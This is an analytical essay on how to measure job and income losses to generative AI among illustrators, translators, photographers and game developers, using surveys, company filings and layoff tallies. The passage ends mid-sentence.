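Most creative occupations are much smaller than this. The last two rows below show the same calculation with the US figures for translators and artists.

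| Occupation | Jobs | People in a 1% sample | Sampling error of the yearly change | Smallest significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 250,000 | 2,500 | 70 | 5.5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 73,900 | 739 | 38 | 10% |
| Craft and fine artists | 28,900 | 289 | 24 | 16% |

Even these thresholds are optimistic, because real surveys interview several people in the same household and give some answers more weight than others, which usually increases the error. Using a comparison group adds more. Researchers can reduce the error by combining several years or occupations, as Makridis did, but a precise average for all artists may still hide a large fall among illustrators.

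The range of plausible values is therefore more informative than whether an estimate is statistically significant. If a survey finds 1% fewer translators, with a margin of error of ten points, the true change could be anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 9%. That would be good evidence against a claim that half of all translators had lost their jobs, but no evidence against a loss of 5%. Similarly, Makridis's results are strong evidence against a collapse in artists' pay by 2023, but much weaker evidence against a modest fall in employment.

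### Losses that a perfect survey would miss

Even with a larger sample, employment figures could miss lost work. Suppose 100 illustrators each have ten commissions a month, and image generators eliminate a fifth of the work. If each illustrator loses two commissions, all 100 still count as working illustrators. If 20 of them lose all their commissions and leave the occupation, employment falls by 20%, although the amount of lost work is the same in both cases.

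Data on hours and earnings can show losses among people who stay in an occupation, but only if the survey assigns their work to the right occupation. According to Eurostat's *Information on data*, the EU's count of cultural employment considers only a person's main job. A teacher who illustrates children's books in the evenings counts as a teacher, so losing every book contract would not change the number of illustrators. The count can also exaggerate losses. An illustrator who takes a part-time shop job and soon works more hours there than on illustration is no longer counted as an illustrator, despite still selling drawings.

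Laliotis and Makridis (2026), in *Les Misérables?*, compared European artists with other workers from 2009 to 2023 and found that artists more often worked part-time, on temporary contracts or in several jobs at once. They did not study AI, but their results suggest that counting people's main jobs is a particularly poor way to measure artistic work.

Surveys also tend to undercount self-employment, since people with a salary may not think to mention a few hundred dollars from stock photographs. If the undercount stayed constant, percentage changes would still be roughly right. But people with small and irregular incomes are the most likely to be missed, and they may also be the first to lose work to AI.

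### UK and European figures

Cultural employment in the EU rose from 7.4 million people in 2021 to 7.7 million in 2022 and 7.9 million in 2024, according to Tsimitakis (2025) in *Resilient by Training, Tired by Flexibility*. Eurostat's *Culture statistics* (2025) reports growth of 1.9% in 2024. The total includes everyone who works in a cultural industry, whatever their occupation, and people with cultural occupations in other industries, so growth in museums or architecture could easily outweigh a loss among illustrators.

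The EU had 8.9 million cultural jobs in 2025, according to *Cultural jobs on the rise as EU signs first-ever culture declaration* (Trindade Pereira, 2026). A rise of a million in one year would be far out of line with the earlier figures, so a change in how Eurostat counts these jobs seems more likely than a sudden boom.

In the UK, the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) includes IT and software companies in its definition of the creative industries. Using survey data, DCMS (2025) estimated that these industries had 2,409,000 jobs in 2024, compared with 2,419,000 in 2023. The 0.4% difference was not statistically significant, but Bristol Creative Industries' *Creative industries sees drop in employee jobs and rise in self-employed roles* (2025) presented it as a decline.

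Employee jobs fell by 31,000 (1.8%), while self-employed jobs rose by 21,000 (3.1%). If this shift is real, companies may have replaced some staff with freelancers. Alternatively, dismissed designers may have gone freelance, and the survey would count each of them as a filled job even if they had too little work. DCMS's earnings figures cover only employees, so they don't help distinguish between these explanations.

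UK creative employment was flat in 2024, after growing by about 3.7% a year between 2011 and 2023. If that growth had continued, there would have been about 2.51 million creative jobs in 2024, roughly 100,000 more than the official estimate. This gap doesn't measure losses to AI, because the earlier trend includes the pandemic boom and interest rates had risen sharply.

The UK data are also becoming less precise. The margin of error for London employment in the sectors DCMS covers, excluding tourism, grew from about 5% in 2019 to 7% in 2024 as fewer people answered the underlying survey. The Office for Statistics Regulation suspended the series' accreditation in August 2025 at DCMS's request. In January 2026 the department's head of statistics announced a pause in the quarterly estimates. Alloway-Lasher (2026), in *Planned Changes to DCMS Economic Estimates*, explained that volatile figures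 had made changes over time harder to detect.

DCMS's *Ad hoc statistical analysis* (2026) breaks UK creative jobs down by detailed occupation, but only for 2022 to 2024 combined. That period includes several months before the main image generators arrived and more than two years afterwards, so the figures can't show whether the number of illustrators changed. Yearly estimates would allow that comparison, but with the current sample they would probably be too imprecise to reveal anything except a very large fall.

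## Surveys of illustrators, translators and other creative workers

Official surveys reach too few illustrators and translators to detect anything but a very large loss, so several professional associations have asked their members whether they have lost work to AI. The answers cover freelance commissions that payroll records miss. But they rely on workers to say why they lost work, and workers often have to guess.

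### What respondents report

The Society of Authors, a UK trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, ran an early survey in January 2024. It invited its 12,500 members and other authors, and 787 people replied, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024).

Later surveys recruited people in other ways. The Association of Photographers (AOP), a UK body with about 3,000 members, has polled them at least three times. Its chief executive, Isabelle Doran, gave the first result in *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves*, and Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* compares the next two. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 artists, most of them in the United States. They recruited the artists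 through a convention, personal contacts and social media, and asked those from social media to prove they were professionals. In Japan, the newspaper Nikkei and the Freelance Association surveyed about 300 visual creators, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

| Respondents | Date | Lost work to AI | Lower income because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translators, Society of Authors | January 2024 | 36% | 43% |
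| Illustrators, Society of Authors | January 2024 | 26% | 37% |
| Photographers, AOP | September 2024 | 30% | – |
| Photographers, AOP | Early 2025 | 58% | – |
| Photographers, AOP | January 2026 | 58% | – |
| Visual artists, Jiang and colleagues | October 2025 to January 2026 | – | 54% |
| Japanese visual creators, Nikkei | March to April 2026 | – | 22% |

These percentages can't be converted into a number of lost jobs, because someone who lost one small commission and someone who lost every client both count as having lost work.

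The most recent figures for UK translators and illustrators almost certainly come from the same survey as those from January 2024. Publishers Weekly quotes percentages for literary translators and the society's illustrators from *Brave New World?*, a joint report published by five creators' organisations in January 2026, and they are identical to the earlier ones. The matching percentages therefore don't show that losses have levelled off. Doran gives a higher figure for illustrators, 32% with an average loss of £9,262, but it may describe a different group.

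Anna Ganley, the society's chief executive, gave a much higher figure to a House of Lords inquiry, saying that 86% of authors surveyed in 2024 and 2025 thought AI had already reduced their ability to earn (Communications and Digital Committee, *AI and copyright*, 2025). In a 2025 survey, 39% of novelists said AI had reduced their income, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

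Part of the difference may be that "ability to earn" is broader than "income". An illustrator who gets fewer enquiries may feel less able to earn while earning as much as before. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 90% of artists said AI had reduced their opportunities for income, but only 54% said it had reduced their income.

The percentages are even higher when surveys ask about the future. Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat" to their livelihood* describes a survey of almost 25,000 Japanese freelancers, over half of them illustrators. Only about 12% reported having lost income. The fear may prove justified, but it isn't evidence of past losses.

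### Photographers who lost work while their incomes rose

Among the AOP's respondents, the average reported loss to AI rose from £14,400 in early 2025 to £34,900 in January 2026. Yet their income also rose 10% over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Doran told the Lords inquiry that the 2025 survey had also found growth, with average turnover up 21% in two years to about £105,000.

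Both can be true, because the loss is measured against what turnover would have been without AI. A photographer with a turnover of £105,000 who lost £14,400 of work to AI would otherwise have had £119,400, so the loss is 12%. That assumes the photographer could have done the lost work in addition to all the other jobs. If losing it freed a week for another client, the net loss is smaller.

Turnover also includes other people's pay. One AOP member reported a £100,000 drop from a lost production, but only about £20,000 of that was for photography. The rest would have paid for studio equipment, a producer, a stylist and the like. The £100,000 overstates the photographer's own loss, but it includes work that other people lost.

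Some of the published figures are wrong. The Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026), a press release, states that members' income is "down by 142%", which is impossible. The 142% is the increase in the average reported loss. PetaPixel puts the total loss at £1,012 million, but 3,000 members losing £34,900 each comes to about £105 million. Even the corrected total assumes that members who didn't answer the survey lost as much as those who did.

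### Pressures that translators name besides AI

For *Love's labour's found?* (2026), Penet, Walker and Lambert asked freelance translators about pay, status and working conditions in general, not only about AI. They emailed 1,100 randomly chosen members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting and invited all members of the Chartered Institute of Linguists through a newsletter. Their analysis covers the 216 respondents who lived in the UK.

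The median translator made a profit of £28,125, adjusted to full-time hours. That is slightly less than the £29,500 median salary of UK workers without a degree, although 70% of the translators had a postgraduate qualification. About 57% were dissatisfied with their income, and 72% said that working conditions had got worse.

The researchers sorted 71 negative comments about income by the reasons translators gave. Of these, 33 cited a shrinking market and falling volumes of work, 15 cited agencies' pressure on prices, and 14 cited clients who undervalue translation. Five cited economic conditions such as Brexit, the pandemic and the cost of living, and three cited the lack of regulation. In all the answers to this question, translators explicitly mentioned technology only five times.

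AI may still have played a larger part than that suggests. If clients switch to machine translation, a translator may notice only that less work is coming in. Technology was also a major theme when respondents discussed their prospects. One respondent whose workload had fallen sharply blamed neural machine translation and described generative AI as still "on the horizon".

Although the paper appeared in 2026, its survey dates from October 2023. It is good evidence that translators were already under several kinds of pressure, but little can be learned from it about how language models affected them later. The Society of Authors ran its survey only three months later, and 43% of the translators who responded blamed generative AI for lower income. The society represents literary translators, whereas many in the earlier survey work for agencies, so their experiences may have differed. The society's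 question also named AI, which probably led more people to blame it.

Illustrators' incomes were falling long before image generators arrived. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, found that the median income of UK visual artists fell by 48.8% after inflation between 2010 and 2023, or about 5% a year. The university's *Research into artists' earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities* reports that the decline affected illustrators, photographers and fine artists alike. An illustrator whose real income was 10% lower in 2025 than in 2023 might sincerely blame AI, even though the earlier trend alone would have produced about the same fall.

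### What a worker can and can't know

Workers can be most certain about a rate cut for correcting machine output. A translator who is offered less to correct a machine's draft can compare the offer with the old rate for the same kind of text. Ganley told the Lords inquiry that literary translators now receive such offers. *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) describes freelancers in other fields whose clients pay them less to repair AI drafts than they once paid for original work. However, translators may not know whether a draft came from a language model or from older translation software.

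A client may also give AI as the reason for a lower offer. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 online freelancers in Bangladesh between May and August 2025. One of them, a marketer whom Hasan calls Israt Jahan, asked a client why the offer was so low, and the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too."

The client may have been bluffing, but if the bluff worked, Jahan lost money she would have earned if generative AI did not exist. This indirect effect of AI would not appear in data on which companies use it.

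Even workers who can see that a price has fallen may not know why. Another of Hasan's interviewees belonged to a freelance community with an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars. People now do it for one to three dollars. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who underbid, then AI and template sites such as Canva.

Workers find it hardest to explain commissions that never came. One illustrator told Creative Boom, a design magazine, that enquiries on Instagram used to be steady but that the past year had been "a ghost town". Potential clients may have used Midjourney, cut their budgets or found somebody cheaper, and they have no reason to tell the illustrator which.

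Surveys can overestimate or underestimate losses to AI when illustrators have to guess why a client left. Suppose 40 out of 100 illustrators lose a regular client, 15 of them because of AI. Five clients admit that they switched to AI, and the other 35 illustrators have to guess. If 20 of those 35 blame AI, the survey's estimate of the share of illustrators who lost work to it will be 25%, rather than the true 15%. If only four do, the estimate will be 9%.

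People also judge AI's effect on their own work differently from its effect on other people's. Of Hasan's 30 interviewees, 21 used AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. But 11 of those 16 were referring to beginners, basic tasks or other kinds of freelancing rather than their own work. A web developer, for example, thought that AI was very bad for graphic designers and writers but that demand for web work was still high. The number of freelancers who say AI is replacing people therefore doesn't show how many have lost work themselves.

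Hasan describes an "adoption bind" in which freelancers use AI to keep up, while clients' and competitors' use of the same tools pushes prices down. This is a plausible account of how pay could fall, but only three interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Most interviewees were students whom Hasan found through personal networks and Facebook groups, so the counts can't be applied to Bangladeshi freelancers in general.

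### Who answers and who has left

About 600 of the AOP's 3,000 members answered the 2026 survey, and 58% of them is 348 people. The share of the whole membership that lost work depends on the 2,400 who didn't answer. If none of them had lost work, it would be 12%, and if all of them had, it would be 92%:

$$\frac{348}{3{,}000} \approx 12\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{348 + 2{,}400}{3{,}000} \approx 92\%$$

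Neither extreme is likely, but photographers who have lost work to AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. If those who didn't answer were half as likely to have lost work as those who did, the true share would be about 35%.

Self-selection is probably stronger in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. About 99% of their respondents disliked generative AI, and 85% never used it in their work. In the Gallup Panel, about one in four US artists used AI frequently. That panel covers a wider range of artists, but the gap is still large. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their recruitment may have attracted people with strong negative views. Their respondents' accounts of lost work may all be accurate, but the figure of 54% probably doesn't apply to artists as a whole.

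A survey invitation can influence who responds and what they say. The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, an invitation to a 2026 survey, mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation before the first question. It also explains that the association will use the answers in its campaigning. The association asks illustrators unaffected by AI to reply too, but they have less reason to spend ten minutes on the questions.

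In a survey of 689 British comics creators, 36% said they "believe or know" that they had lost work or income to generative AI, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *Cartooning International*. Because of that wording, the figure doesn't separate creators who know of a loss, for example because their publisher switched to generated covers, from those who only suspect one.

Members of associations also tend to be established in their careers. The translators in the study by Penet and colleagues had 16 years' experience on average, and the researchers warn that such surveys may under-represent younger translators. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Hasan's interviewees thought that beginners suffered most, whereas the studies of Upwork found larger losses among experienced freelancers.

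Surveys usually leave out people who have given up the work. Suppose 40 out of 100 translators lose work to AI, and 20 of those 40 leave the profession. A survey of the remaining 80 will find that 25% have lost work, not 40%. Penet and colleagues call for research into how many translators leave and why.

Median earnings among full-time illustrators can rise because some of them lose work. In the *State of Illustration 2025* survey, median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the US and UK but falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist (2025). If five full-time illustrators earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and the two lowest earners lose clients and go part-time, the median for full-timers rises from £40,000 to £50,000, although nobody earns more.

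### Questions that would produce better evidence

A better survey would ask respondents about each regular client they lost in the past year. They could say whether the client then used another freelancer, a member of staff, a stock picture, AI or nothing. They could also say whether the client told them this, they saw the replacement themselves or they are guessing. The survey should also ask about work gained, since one illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

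Researchers could measure the effect of wording by asking a random half of respondents an open question about why their income had changed, and asking the other half a question that named AI. If many more people in the second half blamed AI, the wording would account for much of the result.

Several years of income figures for each type of work, preferably from invoices or tax returns, would be even more useful. Suppose a translator's income from marketing texts falls from £20,000 in 2021 to £10,000 in 2025, while their income from certified documents falls by 20%, from £10,000 to £8,000. If both would have fallen by 20% without AI, the translator would have earned £16,000 from marketing texts in 2025, so AI accounts for £6,000 of the £10,000 drop.

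Comparing changes in a translator's income from marketing work and from certified documents is a form of difference-in-differences. The comparison would exaggerate AI's effect if the translator had moved hours from marketing to certified documents, so the survey would need to record hours too. Researchers would also have to follow the same people every year, including those who cancel their membership or change careers.

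Clients could supply the information that workers lack. Hasan proposes interviewing them to test whether claims about AI lower their offers. Interviewers could also ask about the commissions clients never placed, and what they would have paid for without an image generator.

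## Company statements, financial filings and layoff tallies

A company that stops commissioning an illustrator usually knows why, while the illustrator often has to guess, so company statements could fill gaps in surveys of workers. But the law requires companies to disclose very little about why they cut jobs, and they have motives both to exaggerate AI's role and to hide it.

### What companies have to disclose

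Publicly traded US companies file an annual report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The report contains audited accounts, a list of risks to the business and usually the number of employees. Companies must also report a restructuring if its cost is large enough to matter to investors. In the UK, larger companies publish their average headcount and total wage bill. Companies don't generally have to disclose how much they spend on freelance illustrators or translators, and most private US companies publish no accounts.

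Company accounts contain reliable figures but little evidence of what caused them. If a publisher's production costs fall by £5 million, the auditors check that figure, but not whether the saving came from using an image generator.

Risk statements in financial filings are even weaker evidence. Lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong because shareholders can sue a company that failed to warn them of a danger. Getty's warnings that AI-generated images could reduce demand for its pictures don't show that demand has fallen.

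Most of what managers tell investors on earnings calls is voluntary. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than half of the larger listed US technology companies mentioned AI and labour together on their latest calls. That count would include a company that said only that its staff like using Copilot, with no mention of job cuts.

### Reasons to name AI and reasons to avoid it

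If a publisher dismisses 10% of its designers after a 10% fall in sales, blaming weak sales may make shareholders worry about next year, while crediting AI makes the same cut look like progress. The management scholar Peter Cappelli, quoted in CFO Brew's *'AI-related' layoffs may not be all they appear*, called some announcements of AI-related layoffs spin and "the kind of thing investors want to hear".

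A company can also truthfully cite AI as a reason for layoffs without having replaced anyone with it. Another expert in the same article described many current layoffs as companies cutting staff in one area to pay for AI-heavy work in another. If a picture library dismisses ten editors to pay for computing power, AI has indirectly caused the job losses even though it hasn't taken over the editors' work.

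Companies in creative industries probably have stronger motives than others to stay silent about replacing workers with AI. Many customers dislike generated art, unions bargain over its use, and a publisher may need the goodwill of the illustrators it still hires. *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* points out that companies readily celebrate handing repetitive tasks to AI, but risk their reputation if they announce that it has replaced people.

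The timing of layoffs can also hide AI's role. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A magazine might start using an image generator in 2024, keep its designers until advertising slumps in 2026, then lay them off and blame the slump. Companies' stated reasons can therefore overstate or understate AI's role, and no one knows by how much.

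### How Challenger and Goldman count AI layoffs

The best-known tally comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. The counts for each reason add up to the monthly total, so a cut with two causes appears under only one. AI has had its own category since 2023, separate from other technological updates. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) explains that the tally doesn't independently measure what drove each cut.

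The table takes Challenger's overall totals from Blumenfeld (*Challenger Report*, 2026) and its AI counts from reports by Lichtenberg, Giella (*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026) and the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The August to October row comes from subtracting the other published totals.

| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts employers attributed to AI | AI share |
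|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |
| January to November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| August to October 2026 | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The monthly figures vary widely because a few large employers can dominate them, not because AI tools got worse between May and October. The yearly totals are therefore more informative.

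Even the yearly share exaggerates the change. It quadrupled partly because cuts for all other reasons fell by half, from about 1,116,000 to 550,000, helped by a 92% drop in government cuts. If those other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would have been

$$\frac{142{,}393}{142{,}393 + 1{,}116{,}127} \approx 11\%$$

The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI still rose by 160%. That could mean that AI replaced more people, that employers became more willing to cite it as a reason, or both.

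Challenger also counts planned job cuts, which may take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some of those jobs may disappear when people retire, and the company could still change its plans.

Economists at Goldman Sachs keep a similar count and found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000. The totals are close, but both rely on what employers announce, so neither can confirm the other.

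Goldman's count averages about 5,000 layoffs a month. Its separate statistical model estimated that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month. The model is meant to include jobs that companies never filled, which the layoff count leaves out. The two figures cover different periods, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other, but the model's higher figure is consistent with evidence from payrolls and job postings that much of the loss comes through reduced hiring.

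The tallies contain almost no information about illustrators and translators. They leave out lost commissions, and Challenger sorts cuts by the employer's industry, so it counts a designer laid off by an insurer under insurance. Its entertainment category also includes restaurants and hotels. Media companies announced only 6,305 cuts for all reasons in the first eleven months of 2026, under 1% of all announced cuts and 63% fewer than a year earlier.

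### What official layoff notices record

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act and similar state laws require US employers to notify the authorities before a large layoff. Since March 2025, New York's form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff. Employers that tick it must name the technology.

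National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none blamed AI or automation. They cited economic conditions, lost contracts, bankruptcy, the sale of the business or relocation.

If each company had a 2% chance of ticking the box, the chance that none of 160 would do so is

$$0.98^{160} \approx 4\%$$

Probably fewer than one in 50 filers ticked the box. Challenger's 21% is a share of jobs rather than companies, and a few huge employers could account for much of it, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that employers describe layoffs differently to a labour department than to investors.

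The form's wording may explain part of the gap, because employers who don't know how to answer have reason to leave the box empty. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the question as mandatory, but National Law Review notes that the law never changed and that employers may be unsure whether they have to answer. They may also not know whether AI must be the only cause or one of several.

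Few creative businesses would have to file. According to Gutstein and Uddin, a mass layoff must affect at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 whatever their share of the staff. A design agency that dismisses 20 people falls below both thresholds, and freelancers don't count towards either.

A California law that takes effect in July 2027 will require employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff, and the state will publish a summary every quarter, Giella reports. But the law does not change the existing size thresholds or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

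A New York bill would reveal more of the hidden losses. It would require public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs displaced by AI, hours reduced and positions they chose not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). By August 2026, the legislature had passed the bill but the governor had not signed it. The reports would cover only employees, so a publisher could replace all its freelance cover artists with AI without reporting any losses.

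### Getty Images and Shutterstock

Financial filings are more useful than layoff counts for studying stock libraries, because most people who earn money from the libraries aren't employees. If Getty's customers license fewer pictures, Getty pays less in royalties, which make up most of the cost of revenue it reports.

Total revenue can hide that loss. Shutterstock's revenue grew by about 6% in 2023, from $828 million to $875 million, but the company said that $104 million of the 2023 total came from licensing content to AI developers. That leaves $771 million from everything else. If Shutterstock had earned nothing from AI developers in 2022, the rest of its business shrank by 7%. If it had already earned $50 million from them, the rest shrank by about 1%:

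$$\frac{771}{828} - 1 \approx -7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{771}{828 - 50} - 1 \approx -1\%$$

The older business may have done slightly worse than either figure, because the 2023 total includes revenue from Giphy, the library of short animations that Shutterstock bought that June. So AI developers supplied most or all of the growth. Shutterstock shares some of what they pay with contributors, but a photographer who used to sell regularly may receive much less from training data than from ordinary licences.

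The accounts can't show why ordinary licensing was weak, since advertisers were also cautious in 2023 and free photo sites had been taking customers for years. Goldberg and Lam's comparison of image categories is much better evidence that AI images displaced human-made ones, although it covers one marketplace rather than a company's total revenue.

Getty and Shutterstock agreed to merge in January 2025 and expected to save $150 million to $200 million a year by the third year. Getty called off the merger after a regulatory obstacle in the UK, according to Ray (2026) in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*. The UK competition authority wanted Shutterstock's editorial business sold because it feared less competition in news pictures. The companies had earlier offered to sell it, according to Law360's *Getty Abandons Shutterstock Buy Amid Spinoff Mandate*, but Getty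 then chose to drop the deal.

Suppose a picture editor who checks uploads at Shutterstock loses their job. If software took over the checking, that would be direct substitution. If a merger left the new company with two teams of checkers, the immediate cause would be consolidation. But if the image libraries merged only because customers had started generating pictures instead of licensing them, AI would have indirectly caused the job loss, even if no software could check uploads.

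To divide the blame in that last case, a researcher would have to estimate how likely the merger was without AI. Suppose it would have eliminated 300 posts, and that rising costs and free competitors would have given it a 40% chance of happening anyway. The expected loss without AI is then 120 posts. If AI made the merger certain, 180 of the 300 lost posts are attributable to AI on average:

$$300 - (0.40 \times 300) = 180$$

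Begeek's *Getty Images lâche Shutterstock* (2026) presents the failed merger between the two companies as a sign of tension between consolidation and pressure from generative AI. That interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the merger to fail. Credit costs were also a factor. 杨 (2026), in *Getty Images 与 Shutterstock 合并计划告吹*, reports that Getty would redeem notes with an interest rate of 10.5%, and that the two companies' shares were worth less than $800 million in total. The planned company's $3.7 billion value included debt, so it isn't directly comparable with the value of the shares, but investors clearly didn't expect much from either library.

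The deal never closed, so neither company can have cut duplicate jobs after it. Managers may still have left posts empty during the 18-month wait for a decision. Outsiders could easily mistake such a hiring pause for the effect of AI, particularly at a picture library.

### Duolingo's contractors

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, is the clearest case of a company linking lost language work to AI. At the end of 2023 it stopped using about 10% of its contractors, some of whom wrote and translated lessons. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company needed fewer people for that kind of work, partly because of AI.

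In April 2025, Duolingo published a staff memo in which its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, wrote that the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could handle.

The usual explanations other than AI are weak in Duolingo's case. Its revenue grew by about 40% in 2024, so it wasn't short of customers. It had no merger to integrate, and it kept hiring employees. Duolingo had no weak results to explain away by citing AI, although it may still have wanted to impress investors with its use of the technology.

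Two days after the memo, Duolingo launched 148 new courses. It said that its first 100 had taken about 12 years to build and that generative AI had helped it build the new ones in about a year. This comparison overstates the labour saved, because most of the new courses were beginners' versions of languages that Duolingo already taught, adapted for speakers of other languages, and adapting a course takes less work than creating one.

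Without AI, Duolingo would probably have made only a few of the 148 courses, because paying people to write the rest would have cost too much. The loss attributable to AI is therefore only the work contractors would have had on the courses Duolingo would have made anyway. The company has not published enough about its contractors to calculate that loss.

Many users reacted angrily to the memo. Within a month von Ahn wrote that AI was not replacing what employees do, and he later said that Duolingo had never laid off full-time staff. Both statements are compatible with the memo, since contractors aren't employees. His change of emphasis after the reaction illustrates why a company might disclose less in future.

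### RWS and the price of translation

Large translation companies buy a lot of work from freelancers, so their results should be a good place to look for the effect of AI. Reported revenue at RWS, a British company and one of the largest, fell 6% over two years, from about £734 million in the year to September 2023 to £718 million the next year and £690 million the year after.

Exchange rates and the sale of a patent-search business account for some of it. More importantly, revenue depends on price as well as volume. If RWS's average price per word had fallen by 20%, the same revenue would imply that it handled about 17.5% more words:

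$$\frac{0.94}{0.80} \approx 1.175$$

A shrinking translation company could therefore be translating more text than ever. Translation companies also earn revenue from other work. RWS sells machine-translation software and hires people to prepare training data for AI developers, so growth in those businesses could hide a fall in translators' work, much as data licensing may have done at Shutterstock.

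Companies' spending on freelancers would be more revealing than their revenue. Suppose a translation agency's revenue falls from £100 million to £94 million over two years, while its payments to freelancers fall from £50 million to £38 million. Revenue has fallen by 6%, but freelancers' income from the agency has fallen by 24%.

A gap that large could reflect the shift to cheaper post-editing, but the agency could also have moved work to lower-paid translators abroad or to its own staff. An agency could show which happened by publishing the number of words it sends to freelancers, the average rate it pays them and the share of the work that starts from a machine's draft, though commercial secrecy is an obvious reason not to.

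### How much weight a disclosure deserves

Disclosures are stronger evidence when they link a specific tool to a measurable change in paid work. The table ranks four kinds of disclosure from weakest to strongest.

| Disclosure | Example | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A bare mention of AI | "We are reorganising around AI" | Weak sales, spin, a shift of money to AI projects |
| A named tool and task | An image generator now makes the company's blog illustrations | The company might have dropped the illustrations anyway |
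| A matching fall in outside spending | Payments to illustrators fall after the tool arrives | Offshoring, lower fees, more work for salaried staff |
| Output sustained with fewer people | The same number of illustrations with fewer paid hours | Earlier overstaffing, unpaid overtime, lower quality |

Most of the announcements in the Challenger and Goldman tallies fit the first row of the table, or at best the second. Unsupported denials are no better as evidence than unsupported claims. Duolingo's case is stronger than most because the company named the kind of work affected and its output grew, but it has not published what it paid contractors before and after the change.

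Even if a publisher disclosed everything, researchers would need a comparison group, such as similar publishers that forbid generated covers, because the publisher's spending on illustrators might have fallen without generative AI.

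## Layoffs in video games

Most game developers are employees, so layoffs in games leave a public record, unlike lost illustration commissions. The record shows roughly how many people lost their jobs and when, but it contains much less information about why.

### How many jobs studios have cut

There is no official count of games layoffs. Volunteers compile totals from company announcements, legal notices, news reports and posts by dismissed staff. If a studio says only that it is cutting 10% of its workforce, they have to estimate its headcount. They may never hear of a small studio that closes quietly, and they tend to miss testers and artists whose temporary contracts aren't renewed.

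Farhan Noor, a game developer who tracks layoffs, counted about 8,500 in 2022, 10,500 in 2023 and 14,600 in 2024. PC Gamer's *One third of US games industry workers were laid off* (2026) gives more than 16,000 for January 2023 to January 2024. The two counts are compatible because PC Gamer's figure also covers January 2024, when Microsoft and Unity alone announced about 3,700 cuts.

Amir Satvat's Games Community (ASGC), a volunteer group that helps developers find work, runs a newer tracker. *2026年全球游戏行业裁员岗位达10977个 已超过2025年全年* (2026), an article on the Chinese games site 3DM, reports that ASGC recorded 10,977 layoffs in 2026 up to early November and expects about 13,000 for the full year. The table lists ASGC's counts beside the share of Game Developers Conference survey respondents who had lost a job in the previous 12 months.

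| Year | ASGC tracker | GDC respondents laid off within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | over 15,000 | 11% |
| 2025 | 9,197 | 17% |
| 2026 | 10,977 to early November | about 23% |

The last percentage combines two results in GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. In the November 2026 survey, 34% of respondents had lost a job in the past two years, and 68% of those had lost it in the past 12 months.

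Both sources show layoffs rising in 2026, but they differ on 2025, when the tracker's count fell by more than a third and the survey's percentage rose by half. The survey's January 2026 edition covers 2025, because respondents answered between 4 November and 5 December, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs, GenAI views, unionization*. For that edition, GDC rewrote its questions and made more effort to reach marketers, executives and investors, which may explain some of the difference. GDC warned against comparing the results with earlier years.

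Parzl (2026) reports in *Entlassungswelle* that the organisers think people who had lost a job were probably over-represented in November. The tracker could instead undercount layoffs if journalists stopped reporting small ones once they became routine.

The November survey, with more than 2,600 respondents from 69 countries, according to Takahashi (2026) in *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption, labor*, also included a larger share of Americans, 63% instead of 54%. Of the Americans, 39% had lost a job within two years, compared with 26% of the others. With January's mix of countries, the November result would have been

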